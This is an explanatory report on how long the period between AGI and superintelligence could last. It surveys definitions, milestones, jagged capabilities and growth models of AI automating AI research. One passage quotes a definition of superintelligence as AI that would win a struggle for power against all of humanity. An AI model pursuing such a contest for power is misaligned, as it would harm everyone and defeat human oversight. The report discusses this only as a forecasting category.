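# The period between AGI and superintelligence: how long it could last and what it could make possible

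## What AGI and superintelligence mean, and what lies between them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most kinds of mental work about as well as a person. Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that does nearly all such work far better than people, including people working together in large organisations. Neither term has an agreed definition. Both ideas were speculative until recently, but many of the largest AI companies now treat AGI as a target for the coming decade, and some forecasters expect superintelligence soon after it.

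The intermediate period is the time between the first AGI and the first superintelligence. If it lasts years, governments, companies and laboratories will have time to work with AI that is broadly capable but that they can still outperform at some tasks. If it lasts only months, most of them will hardly have reacted before much stronger AI arrives. Estimates of its length range from almost nothing to decades. Much of that range comes from disagreement about how AI develops, but some of it comes from people defining the period's start and end differently.

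### Where the period starts and ends

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind analysis, places AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. This matches the "competent" grade in Levels of AGI, an earlier DeepMind scheme. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), that scheme has five grades for how well a system performs (emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman) and assesses the breadth of its abilities separately.

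Defining AGI by the median person specifies which human it must match. Looser definitions, which require AGI to do almost everything "a human" can do, leave this open. If the standard is a composite of the best expert in every field, no living person meets it. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, relays this objection from a *Nature* article by Eddy Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argue that human-level machine intelligence has already arrived.

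Superintelligence is a far higher bar than AGI, because the system must beat the best that a large, well-coordinated group of human experts could do on virtually every task people care about. Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of experts, about the size of a whole research field or a large corporation, working on a single problem for ten years with the technology and textbooks of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. It may consist of millions of copies working in parallel. AlphaGo, which beat the best Go players, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify, because each is superhuman in only one domain.

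The 2010 date keeps the standard from rising as AI gives people better tools and so lets them do more. Without a fixed date, in the extreme case, a group of experts could meet any challenge by building a superintelligence and giving it the problem. The DeepMind group also considered and rejected a "human obsolescence" test, under which AI counts as superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it no longer improves the result. That test could set a much higher bar if people with AI tools continue to contribute something for a long time.

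They don't try to draw either line exactly, because they treat intelligence as a continuum. The idea comes from a formal measure that two of the paper's authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, proposed in 2007. The Legg-Hutter score of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ runs over every task environment that a computer could simulate, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the reward the agent can expect to collect there, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment, so that simpler environments count for more. Nobody can calculate the score in practice. What Genewein and colleagues take from it is that the scale has no natural step at the human level, or anywhere else, so the exact thresholds matter little as long as AGI and ASI lie far apart. That is reasonable for studying how AI might get from one to the other. It's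 less comfortable for anyone who wants to know how long the journey takes, since moving either mark changes the answer.

### Finer milestones

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, mostly avoids the word AGI and tracks narrower milestones. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of how AI speeds up AI research, defines a test for each one.

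- **Automated Coder.** Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, describe this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).** A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world without AI, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put it. What an SAR adds to an Automated Coder is "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.
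- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).** The AI equals or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once.
- **Superintelligence (ASI).** The AI's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

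The last test uses standard deviations, which measure how far a score lies from the middle of a population. If the best human in a field is four standard deviations above the median professional, an ASI must be eight above the best human, or twelve above the median. No human sample includes anyone near that level, so the test is more a description of a goal than a practical measurement. The SAR test is easier to picture but leaves out a great deal, since an AI could take over AI research while remaining poor at interpreting images, for example.

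*Four Phases of AGI*, an essay written when GPT-4 was a leading model, divides the same progression into four phases: below-human, human-level, moderately superhuman and superintelligent. Human-level AI can do a wide range of valuable human tasks, though not necessarily all of them. AI becomes moderately superhuman when people regularly see it do things that no human they know of could do. It becomes superintelligent when it would win a struggle for power against all of humanity; in the moderately superhuman phase, either side could win. The boundaries between phases are blurry, and the phases can differ greatly in length. In the essay's example, AI is human-level from 2025 to 2028, moderately superhuman from 2028 to 2035, and superintelligent after that.

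### One path, two answers

The same course of AI progress could put the length of the period at months or a decade, depending on the definitions chosen. As an invented example, suppose AI masters coding early and ordinary office reasoning soon after, spends eight years short of the best researchers' judgement, and then covers the last stretch quickly.

| Imagined date | What AI can do by then | Name of the milestone |
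|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | Do more for a leading AI company's software than all its human engineers | Automated Coder |
| January 2028 | Match the median person at most cognitive tasks | AGI (DeepMind's meaning) |
| March 2036 | Do more for AI research than the best human researchers without AI | SAR |
| June 2037 | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | TED-AI |
| December 2037 | Lead the best humans by twice their lead over the median professional | ASI (AI Futures Project's meaning) |
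| January 2038 | Beat tens of thousands of coordinated experts | ASI (DeepMind's meaning) |

By the DeepMind definitions, the intermediate period lasts ten years, from January 2028 to January 2038. But the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that "AGI" means TED-AI in the group's charts of its past forecasts, and the period from TED-AI to the group's own ASI is six months. Two people who agree on every row of the table could therefore appear to disagree by a factor of twenty about how long the period lasts. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) already applies the word "superintelligence" to an SAR, which gives a little over eight years from DeepMind's starting point.

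The one-month gap between the last two rows is a guess. *Four Phases of AGI* points out that large corporations and governments employ between hundreds of thousands and tens of millions of people, so there may be many orders of magnitude between an AI that can outcompete one person and an AI that can outcompete a society. But headcount probably exaggerates the distance, because software is easy to copy. A company with one TED-AI can run as many copies as its computers can hold, and each copy can start with everything the original has learned. It is unclear how much the copies would gain from working together.

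"Takeoff speed" causes similar confusion. People use it for how fast AI goes from about human level to superintelligence, and also for how fast its effects on the world grow. Even in the first sense, the starting point varies. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts the years up to an Automated Coder or an SAR as "timelines" and only the time from SAR to ASI and beyond as "takeoff". (METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.) Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project has also given odds for takeoff counted from the Automated Coder. On the imagined path, getting to the project's ASI takes 21 months from SAR and more than ten years from the Automated Coder. So takeoff can be fast in METR's sense even if the intermediate period is long, provided the slow part comes before the SAR.

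### Jagged capabilities

All of these schemes are harder to use because AI improves unevenly. Researchers call its capabilities jagged because they are far above people's at some tasks and below them at others.

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure how uneven a model's abilities are. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation. In their illustration, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on a 2025 mathematics competition, against a human average of 6.24. That is 1.99 standard deviations above average, which would place it in about the top 3% of the human comparison group. On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, which is 1.02 standard deviations below average, in roughly the bottom 16%. The mean of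 the two results is about half a standard deviation above the human average, which doesn't describe the model's performance on either test. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above the human average on both tests, and its two results were closer together.

Morris and colleagues therefore treat a system's level of AGI as a floor, which its abilities at some tasks exceed. When that floor reaches the level of the median person, the system will already be far better than that at some tasks, so Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. AI becomes superhuman at one task after another over years, some of which may come before AGI, so no single moment fits the description "widely capable but not yet superhuman." Even before AGI, a system that is strong enough at some tasks could transform particular industries, or speed up AI research itself, while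 still failing at things most people find easy.

Jaggedness also means that the best systems have met some people's definitions of AGI but remain well short of others'. Toner argues in *The term AGI is almost useless* that if AI had improved smoothly, all the common definitions might have been met at about the same time, and the differences between them would not have mattered. Early in 2026 the policy writer Dean Ball said that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 basically met OpenAI's definition, which is highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Ajeya Cotra disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, pointing out, for example, that the model could not yet run a vending machine at a profit.

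The length of the period depends partly on how long the weak spots last, because superintelligence in either sense requires strength at virtually everything. *CogGym* (2026) offers some evidence that they are disappearing slowly. It compares 50 language models with human participants on 258 experiments about common-sense reasoning, drawn from 100 papers. Newer and larger models match human judgements better, but they have improved much more slowly here than on mathematics and coding. On text, the best model's fit to human answers is 0.59, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.93 when half of the participants are used to predict the other half. On video the figures are 0.43 and 0.92. However, the test measures resemblance to people, so a model can score lower by being right where they are wrong.

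Memory is another possible weak spot. One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* notes that language models don't learn new tasks permanently from experience, and suggests that AI might become extremely capable without ever quite covering the full range of human work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which scores models across ten areas of cognition, adds that strengths can hide such gaps, as when a model that looks things up well seems to have a memory it lacks. But Morris and colleagues concede that a sufficiently advanced AI might find and repair its own deficits. If so, the jagged stage could end abruptly, and the last weak spots would not delay superintelligence for long.

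The models of December 2026 are at or near the beginning of the intermediate period, but there is no agreement on whether they have entered it. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, records that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and did not formally declare it. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. His standard is stricter than matching the median person, since it requires a model to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. Nearly meeting it suggests that the model already outperforms the median person on much computer work. Genewein and colleagues nonetheless describe current models as not yet general enough, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds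 that existing tests neither cover the breadth of human cognition nor compare models reliably with people. In the *Four Phases* scheme, today's models are in the human-level band, with some abilities well into the next one. Genewein and colleagues' list of feats includes an AI run that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted the patches on its own. On the AI Futures Project's list, current models fall short of an SAR, which Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027, and they are far from superintelligence by either definition.

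### How the period could be long

Capability itself might grow slowly. New ideas may become harder to find, and experiments need computing power, which intelligence alone can't supply. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, also written in the GPT-4 era, predicted on these grounds that AI modestly better than people would be around for years, if not decades. It argued that intelligence is often not what limits a project, since even a million Einsteins would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for results. The AI Futures Project's model also allows for self-improvement to fizzle out after an SAR, so that superintelligence has to wait for more computing power.

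Capability might also grow fast while its effects arrive slowly. Mowshowitz separates the time until an AI with some ability exists from the time until it affects the physical world. The effects can come much later because factories take time to build and drugs take time to test. Such a lag lengthens the time during which ordinary life looks as it would between AGI and superintelligence. It doesn't lengthen the intermediate period itself, which ends when the first superintelligence exists, even if no one outside a laboratory has noticed. Effects can also keep growing without new capability. Genewein and colleagues expect falling costs to spread today's abilities widely even if the best models stop improving.

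People might also deliberately hold development back, which is easy to overlook because the best-known forecasts exclude it. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has given its dates on the condition that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. In November, Lifland and colleagues predicted an SAR in 2027 and, in the same post, called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A forecast that superintelligence will be feasible by 2029 could be correct, and superintelligence could still not exist in 2035 if companies or governments chose to wait.

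Different evidence bears on each possibility. Growth models and tests of AI can provide some evidence about whether AI capabilities will advance slowly, and adoption figures can do the same for whether the effects will arrive slowly. None of these is much help in predicting whether governments will agree to a pause or keep to one.

The years in question are 2031 to 2041, five to fifteen years after December 2026. If AGI arrives in 2027 and there is still no superintelligence in 2031, the period will have lasted about four years; if there is still none in 2041, it will have lasted about fourteen. If AGI arrives later, say in 2034, the period will start inside this window. Some forecasters expect an SAR in 2027. For the period to be still running in 2031, they would have to be wrong about the SAR or about how quickly superintelligence follows it, or someone would have to have slowed development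 down. The AI Futures Project uses a rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The steady growth in computing power and efficiency behind recent AI goes back a decade or somewhat more, so by that rule it supports projections to the later 2030s. There is much less evidence to support projections for 2041.

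## Growth models of AI that improves AI

When AI does AI research, each improvement speeds up the next one, because better or cheaper AI amounts to more researchers. Each improvement also uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas are harder to find. How soon superintelligence follows AGI depends heavily on which effect is stronger. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for how research effort turns into new technology, and most quantitative work on AI that improves AI starts from it.

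### The core equation

Let $S$ be the level of AI software. Modellers usually measure it as efficiency: if $S$ doubles, the same AI needs half as much computing power, or "compute". Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies Jones's equation to software. (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks trends in AI.) With a small change of symbols, the equation is

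$$g = \frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = \theta\, R^{\lambda}\, S^{-\beta}$$

The growth rate $g$ depends on research effort $R$ and the current level of software $S$. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is below 1, some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 1, the growth rate a team of fixed size can achieve halves each time $S$ doubles. The constant $\theta$ only sets the overall pace.

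Human research teams grow as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all the research, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers whenever $S$ doubles. If compute stays fixed, $R$ therefore rises in proportion to $S$, and

$$g \propto S^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$, which economists usually call the returns to research. It equals the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If $r$ is above 1, progress accelerates. If it is exactly 1, growth is steadily exponential, and if it is below 1, progress slows down.

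Modest differences in $r$ greatly change how long it takes to reach superintelligence. Suppose that $\beta$ is 1, that the first doubling of $S$ after AI takes over the research takes four months, and that superintelligence is ten doublings away, about a thousandfold gain. Each doubling then takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before it.

| $r$ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
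|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 1.1 months | 23 months |
| 1.0 | The same | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.7 | 23% longer | 26 months | 121 months |

Moving $r$ from 1.2 to 0.7 lengthens the total from two years to ten. The total also depends on how many doublings separate AI that can do all AI research from superintelligence, which nobody knows. With 17 doublings, a bit more than a hundred-thousandfold gain, the three totals become 28 months, 68 months and 48 years. A lower $\beta$ brings the cases closer together. At $\beta = 0.5$, ten doublings take about 30 months when $r$ is 1.2 and about 67 months when it is 0.7.

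The totals in this example start when AI takes over the research completely, roughly the SAR milestone, so they exclude any years between AGI and an SAR.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can't observe $r$ directly, but they can estimate it from past growth rates. If software has improved at a steady rate for years while research effort also grew at a steady rate, the extra effort must have exactly offset the extra difficulty, and $r$ is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort.

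The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers estimate how much each update improves its play, and there are records of the tests they ran to develop those updates. From these data, Epoch AI estimated $r$ at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a value above 1 is still possible. Its median estimates for four other kinds of software, including computer vision and reinforcement learning, were all above 1, but each is based on a single average growth rate. For the US economy as a whole, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues had earlier estimated $r$ at about 0.32. Software research seems to have much higher returns than research in general, though perhaps not high enough for it to accelerate by itself.

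Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made a similar calculation for leading AI companies, using OpenAI's growth since late 2022. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. Compute makes up roughly two thirds of research spending, so weighting it by that share gives growth in research effort of about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year. That puts $r$ at about 0.96, very close to the threshold. The calculation leaves out ideas that AI companies took from universities, where research has probably grown more slowly, so the true value may be higher.

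The software figure is the weakest of these inputs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects published estimates with error bars running from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Anson Ho's best guess in that article is tenfold, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, close to where the illustration above begins. If software had improved tenfold a year while inputs grew as Ho and Whitfill estimate, $r$ would be 2. The ends of Ho's range give 0.6 and 3.4. With those values, ten doublings in the illustration would take between five months and almost 16 years.

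Forethought, a research nonprofit, has leaned towards the higher values. In its *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that the evidence points to feedback strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. A software intelligence explosion is runaway progress in AI software without new hardware. Ho agrees with them that the commonly used figure of threefold progress a year is too low, and that correcting it makes an explosion look more likely.

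But Ho also found a reason to think that all such estimates overstate how much researchers contributed. In one experiment, a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small training run. In a run thirty times larger, it was 26 times as efficient. A simple extrapolation to the largest runs of 2024 gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. If that is right, much of the measured progress came from using a few good ideas at ever larger scale, and a company with fixed compute couldn't repeat it. The largest run in the experiment was about 100,000 times smaller than those 2024 runs, so the size of the correction is very uncertain. Better training data probably explains much of the progress as well, and AI researchers might be able to improve data without larger runs. On balance, Ho came to think an explosion less likely than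 he had before, but he didn't rule it out.

### The dispute over compute

AI research takes more than thinking. People have to try ideas out, and their experiments use compute. With $K$ for experiment compute and $L$ for labour, human or AI, a standard way to combine the two is

$$R = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

The parameter $\rho$ sets how easily one input can replace the other, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight compute gets. When $\rho$ is 0, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, $R = K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$, in which extra labour always helps, though by less and less. When $\rho$ is negative, holding either input fixed puts a ceiling on research effort, so fixed compute limits it no matter how many AI researchers there are. The table shows how much research effort rises if compute stays fixed and both inputs have equal weight.

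| AI labour | Cobb-Douglas ($\rho = 0$) | $\rho = -0.2$ | $\rho = -0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 3.2 times | 2.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 10 times | 4.9 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times | 24 times | 5.6 times |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32 times | 5.7 times |

Even the mild Cobb-Douglas case greatly weakens the argument for acceleration. With two thirds of the weight on compute, as Ho and Whitfill assume, $r$ falls to a third of its value when only labour grows. Their value of 0.96 becomes about 0.32, and the more generous value of 2 becomes 0.67, at which ten doublings would take more than eleven years.

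A ceiling on research effort instead produces a burst of progress followed by a stall. Suppose abundant AI labour cuts the first doubling from four months to three weeks, and research effort then stops rising. With $\beta$ at 1, each later doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The first five doublings would take under two years, but all ten would take almost sixty. In practice, companies keep buying chips, so progress after the burst would follow hardware growth.

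Epoch AI researchers have argued that something like this ceiling is likely. From an estimate for US manufacturing that corresponds to a $\rho$ of about −0.4, they concluded that software-only acceleration would run out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He points out that manufacturing estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also describe factories that hire more workers, whereas AI researchers would get smarter and faster as well as more numerous. With a $\rho$ of −0.4, trillions of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only about sixfold. Davidson finds that implausible, because such researchers could run smaller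 experiments, design them better and stop failing ones early. He thinks $\rho$ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

Davidson also replies that efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments. A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs, and so grow along with the models. Davidson responds that the world's computers could run fewer such experiments as the past decade went on, yet software progress didn't slow down. This is a fair point, but it is weaker if Ho is right about scale, because growing training runs would have kept measured progress high during those years.

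*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily compute and labour can replace each other in AI research, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It looks at how each company's mix of compute and staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. If a company responds by buying far more compute per employee, the two are probably good substitutes. The elasticity of substitution, $1/(1-\rho)$, is above 1 when compute and labour replace each other easily and below 1 when they don't. The estimate is 2.58 using raw compute, but −0.10 using the number of near-frontier experiments that the compute could run. The second figure is effectively zero, which means that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

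At 2.58, acceleration requires only that $r$ exceed 1, but near zero it requires ideas to get *easier* to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. The data don't really show which result is right. There are only 27 observations, and research compute is mostly a guess, set at one third of training compute for every company in every year. If the true ratio was different but constant, the error would do no harm, but if it changed over the decade, the error could badly distort the results, especially the one near zero.

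Davidson's and Ho's estimates are closer than the argument between them suggests. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance of a gain of at least a hundred-thousandfold within a year on existing hardware. Ho gives about a 15% chance of nearly the same event, five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. Both estimates are weak evidence for a long intermediate period, because a far smaller gain could end the period quickly. The illustration with $r = 1.2$ reaches superintelligence in under two years, with progress that falls far short of a hundred-thousandfold gain in a year.

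### The strength of the loop in 2026

The models described so far assume that AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether the loop of AI improving AI is already strong enough to sustain itself while people still do part of the work. They multiply three quantities, and a product above 1 means progress would accelerate even if staff and compute stopped growing.

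- **The return to research**, which is $r$ again. They set it at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score across many benchmarks. It rises about 6.5 points each time efficiency multiplies by 2.7.
- **The effect of capability on research**, meaning the percentage by which research productivity rises with each extra point on the index.

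The product of the first two factors is $1 \times 6.5$, so the third must be at least 15% for the loop to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that the third factor has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, which makes the product of all three about 0.6. They add that the 9% figure has been rising and that a self-sustaining acceleration is possible in the near future.

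This conclusion again depends on the disputed growth rate of software efficiency. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year rather than threefold, the return to research roughly doubles and the threshold drops to about 7%, so 9% exceeds it. But research inputs may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of research spending this represents.

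Cunningham and colleagues also describe ways for an acceleration to start and then stop, which they call a growth spurt. AI may improve only some of the processes that go into a model. If two processes each use half of the compute and AI makes one of them need almost none, overall efficiency only doubles, and further gains depend on the other process. Some gains also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses chips at 50% of their capacity can improve at most twofold.

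AI progress could also accelerate in only some areas. AI can check its own results when it looks for better algorithms, so it might become superhuman at this and at similar work, such as mathematics and coding, while its other abilities improve more slowly for lack of data. The period between AGI and superintelligence could then continue for years after AI research had sped up sharply.

### More copies or better AI

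In the core equation, doubling $S$ means that a company can run twice as many copies of the same AI, not that any copy is smarter. Ho and Whitfill remark that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably achieve very little. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, says that such models describe a "labour explosion" but do not model the intelligence explosion itself. He treats them as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could always work on making AI smarter whenever that would be more effective.

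Recent papers try to separate the two. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) distinguishes gains that make an existing AI cheaper to run from gains that let a company train a more capable AI on the same chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives each kind its own rate of return. As long as people still have to do some of the tasks, research capacity has a ceiling:

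$$\overline{R}(\alpha) = L\,(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

Here $L$ is human labour, $\alpha$ is the share of tasks AI can do, and $\sigma$, which is below 1, measures how well one task can replace another. If tasks can't replace each other at all ($\sigma = 0$), AI that can do 99% of tasks raises the ceiling 100-fold, because people can concentrate on the remaining 1%. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the same AI raises it 10,000-fold. More capable AI raises the ceiling, and more efficient AI supplies the labour to get close to it. Capability gains alone can't keep growth exponential, because the number of AI researchers would stay the same while ideas got harder to find. With efficiency gains alone, progress slows as people become the bottleneck.

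That second case resembles a plausible stage of the intermediate period, in which AI is cheap and plentiful but still can't do some part of research. How long this stage lasts depends on how quickly AI becomes able to do the last few percent of tasks, and little on $r$.

The core equation also leaves out the limit that time places on growth. When $r$ is above 1, the equation sends $S$ to infinity at a definite date, which is 31 months into the illustration with $r = 1.2$. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. He objects that an AI has to be built and tested before it can help build its successor, and he calls the length of this cycle the generation time. Unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, $S$ can't reach infinity at any finite date, however large the improvement in each generation. Growth can still be faster than exponential. For example, if the growth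 rate rises with the logarithm of $S$, then $S$ grows as an exponential of an exponential but remains finite at every date.

The length of the intermediate period depends more on growth in the first few years than on what happens near infinity. Suppose that each doubling needs a new generation, and that a generation takes at least three months. Ten doublings at $r = 1.2$ would then take about 32 months instead of 23, which is still far less than a decade. For generation time alone to stretch the period to a decade, each of the ten generations would have to take a year.

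Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that a sudden, large increase in AI researchers would require a way to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. Effective research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of organising them. In the past the researchers were usually scarcer, but if their number grew a thousandfold in a year or two, the means of organising them could easily become the limit.

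### Four models of the whole path

Some models run from today's AI through the automation of research and beyond, and each handles the gap before superintelligence differently.

**Davidson's compute-centric framework (2023)** was one of the earliest of these models. It uses the human brain's compute to estimate how much compute it would take to train AGI. It then divides AI research and chip design into many tasks and assumes that AI takes them over gradually as effective compute (compute multiplied by software efficiency) grows from the level needed for 20% of tasks to the level needed for all of them. Automation speeds up research, which raises effective compute further. With Davidson's settings, AGI arrived around 2040, and he guessed that superintelligence would follow in less than a year. He defines AGI as AI that can do all of these tasks, so much of the intermediate period would come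 before AGI in his sense. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and according to the AI Futures Project, updating the inputs moves AGI to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

**GATE**, from Epoch AI, uses the same brain-based estimate and gradual automation, but also models the wider economy, where income from AI pays for more chips, which make better AI. Its main assumption is that investment responds to what AI earns. With median settings, it predicts AGI in 2034. The model continues past full automation, but its creators don't claim that it models that stage well, so it is of little use for studying the gap between AGI and superintelligence.

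**The AI Futures Model (December 2025)** extrapolates METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete, instead of comparing AI with the brain. Once AI becomes an Automated Coder, the model tracks research taste, meaning how much AI learns from each experiment, because coding is then abundant and compute for experiments soon becomes scarce. The central question is whether better taste can make up for new ideas becoming harder to find, without any additional compute.

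In the median case, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last, but in 38% of simulations the doublings get faster. In the group's earlier model, made for *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last, and 17% of the newer simulations speed up at least that much. In the illustration above, ten doublings would take about 13 months at the earlier model's ratio and 104 months at the newer model's median ratio. The actual forecasts are closer together because the newer model also lets compute grow.

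With Eli Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year and a 43% chance within three. His own estimates in December 2025 were higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI speeding up chip production. In the model, early automation tends to go with a fast takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, wasn't sure this was right, because if automation came later, AI would have far more compute available from the start.

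**METR's simpler model (February 2026)**, by Thomas Kwa, has 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33. Its equation is the core one with compute $C$ and partial automation added:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}$$

AI does a fraction $f$ of research tasks, and people do the rest. This fraction rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. When AI does 90% of the tasks, human researchers can put ten times as much effort into the remaining 10%. Kwa assumes that $f$ always stays below 1 and that research taste isn't a separate skill. Under these assumptions, software can't have runaway growth unless staff or compute does too.

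Even so, the median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. In most runs, software efficiency improves 1,000- to 10-million-fold by 2035, and research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold. A low $r$ is therefore not enough to make the decade slow. In these simulations, the feedback loop would die out if compute were fixed, but growth in compute and staff still brings progress past the equivalent of ten doublings. Kwa found that 99% automation came after 2036 only when returns diminished steeply and automation was slow. The model stops short of superintelligence, so it doesn't estimate the full length of the period between AGI and superintelligence. But if AGI in the median-person sense arrived in 2027, about five years of that period would pass before near-complete automation on the model's median path.

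His starting values may already be too cautious. He assumed that AI did between a quarter and a half of AI research tasks in January 2026, which in his model makes researchers 1.3 to 2 times as productive. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's staff later reported being about four times as productive, which in the model would mean AI was doing three quarters of the tasks. However, such self-reports are hard to interpret.

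### Where the parameters come from

Kwa built the simpler model partly because the larger one was sensitive to a single setting, which determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. METR reports that this setting alone could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubts that anyone can estimate it accurately, because a time horizon is too vaguely defined once tasks get very long. His model's inputs are easier to understand, but he describes them as "basically educated guesses", taken from other models and from asking around. He says that testing the model on past data is probably impossible, since AI did very little AI research before 2025.

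The AI Futures Project is equally open that only some of the values in its model have data behind them and the rest are intuition. Evidence about research taste is especially thin. Forethought mentions a survey by Lifland and Kokotajlo of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. For *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) asked various people to estimate how far software could improve before reaching physical limits. In a later discussion of the paper, its author accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range in the simulations, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

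The choice of equations can matter more than the evidence used in them. Between *AI 2027* and the December 2025 model, the AI Futures Project's forecast for full automation of coding became three to five years later. The group attributes most of this change to better modelling, including fixing a mistake that had left out diminishing returns, and less to AI progress in the meantime. With Lifland's median settings, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031. Eleven months after the model came out, the group was predicting a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), a harder milestone, for 2027. Kokotajlo had said at the model's release that he didn't trust it much on timelines and trusted it even less on takeoff.

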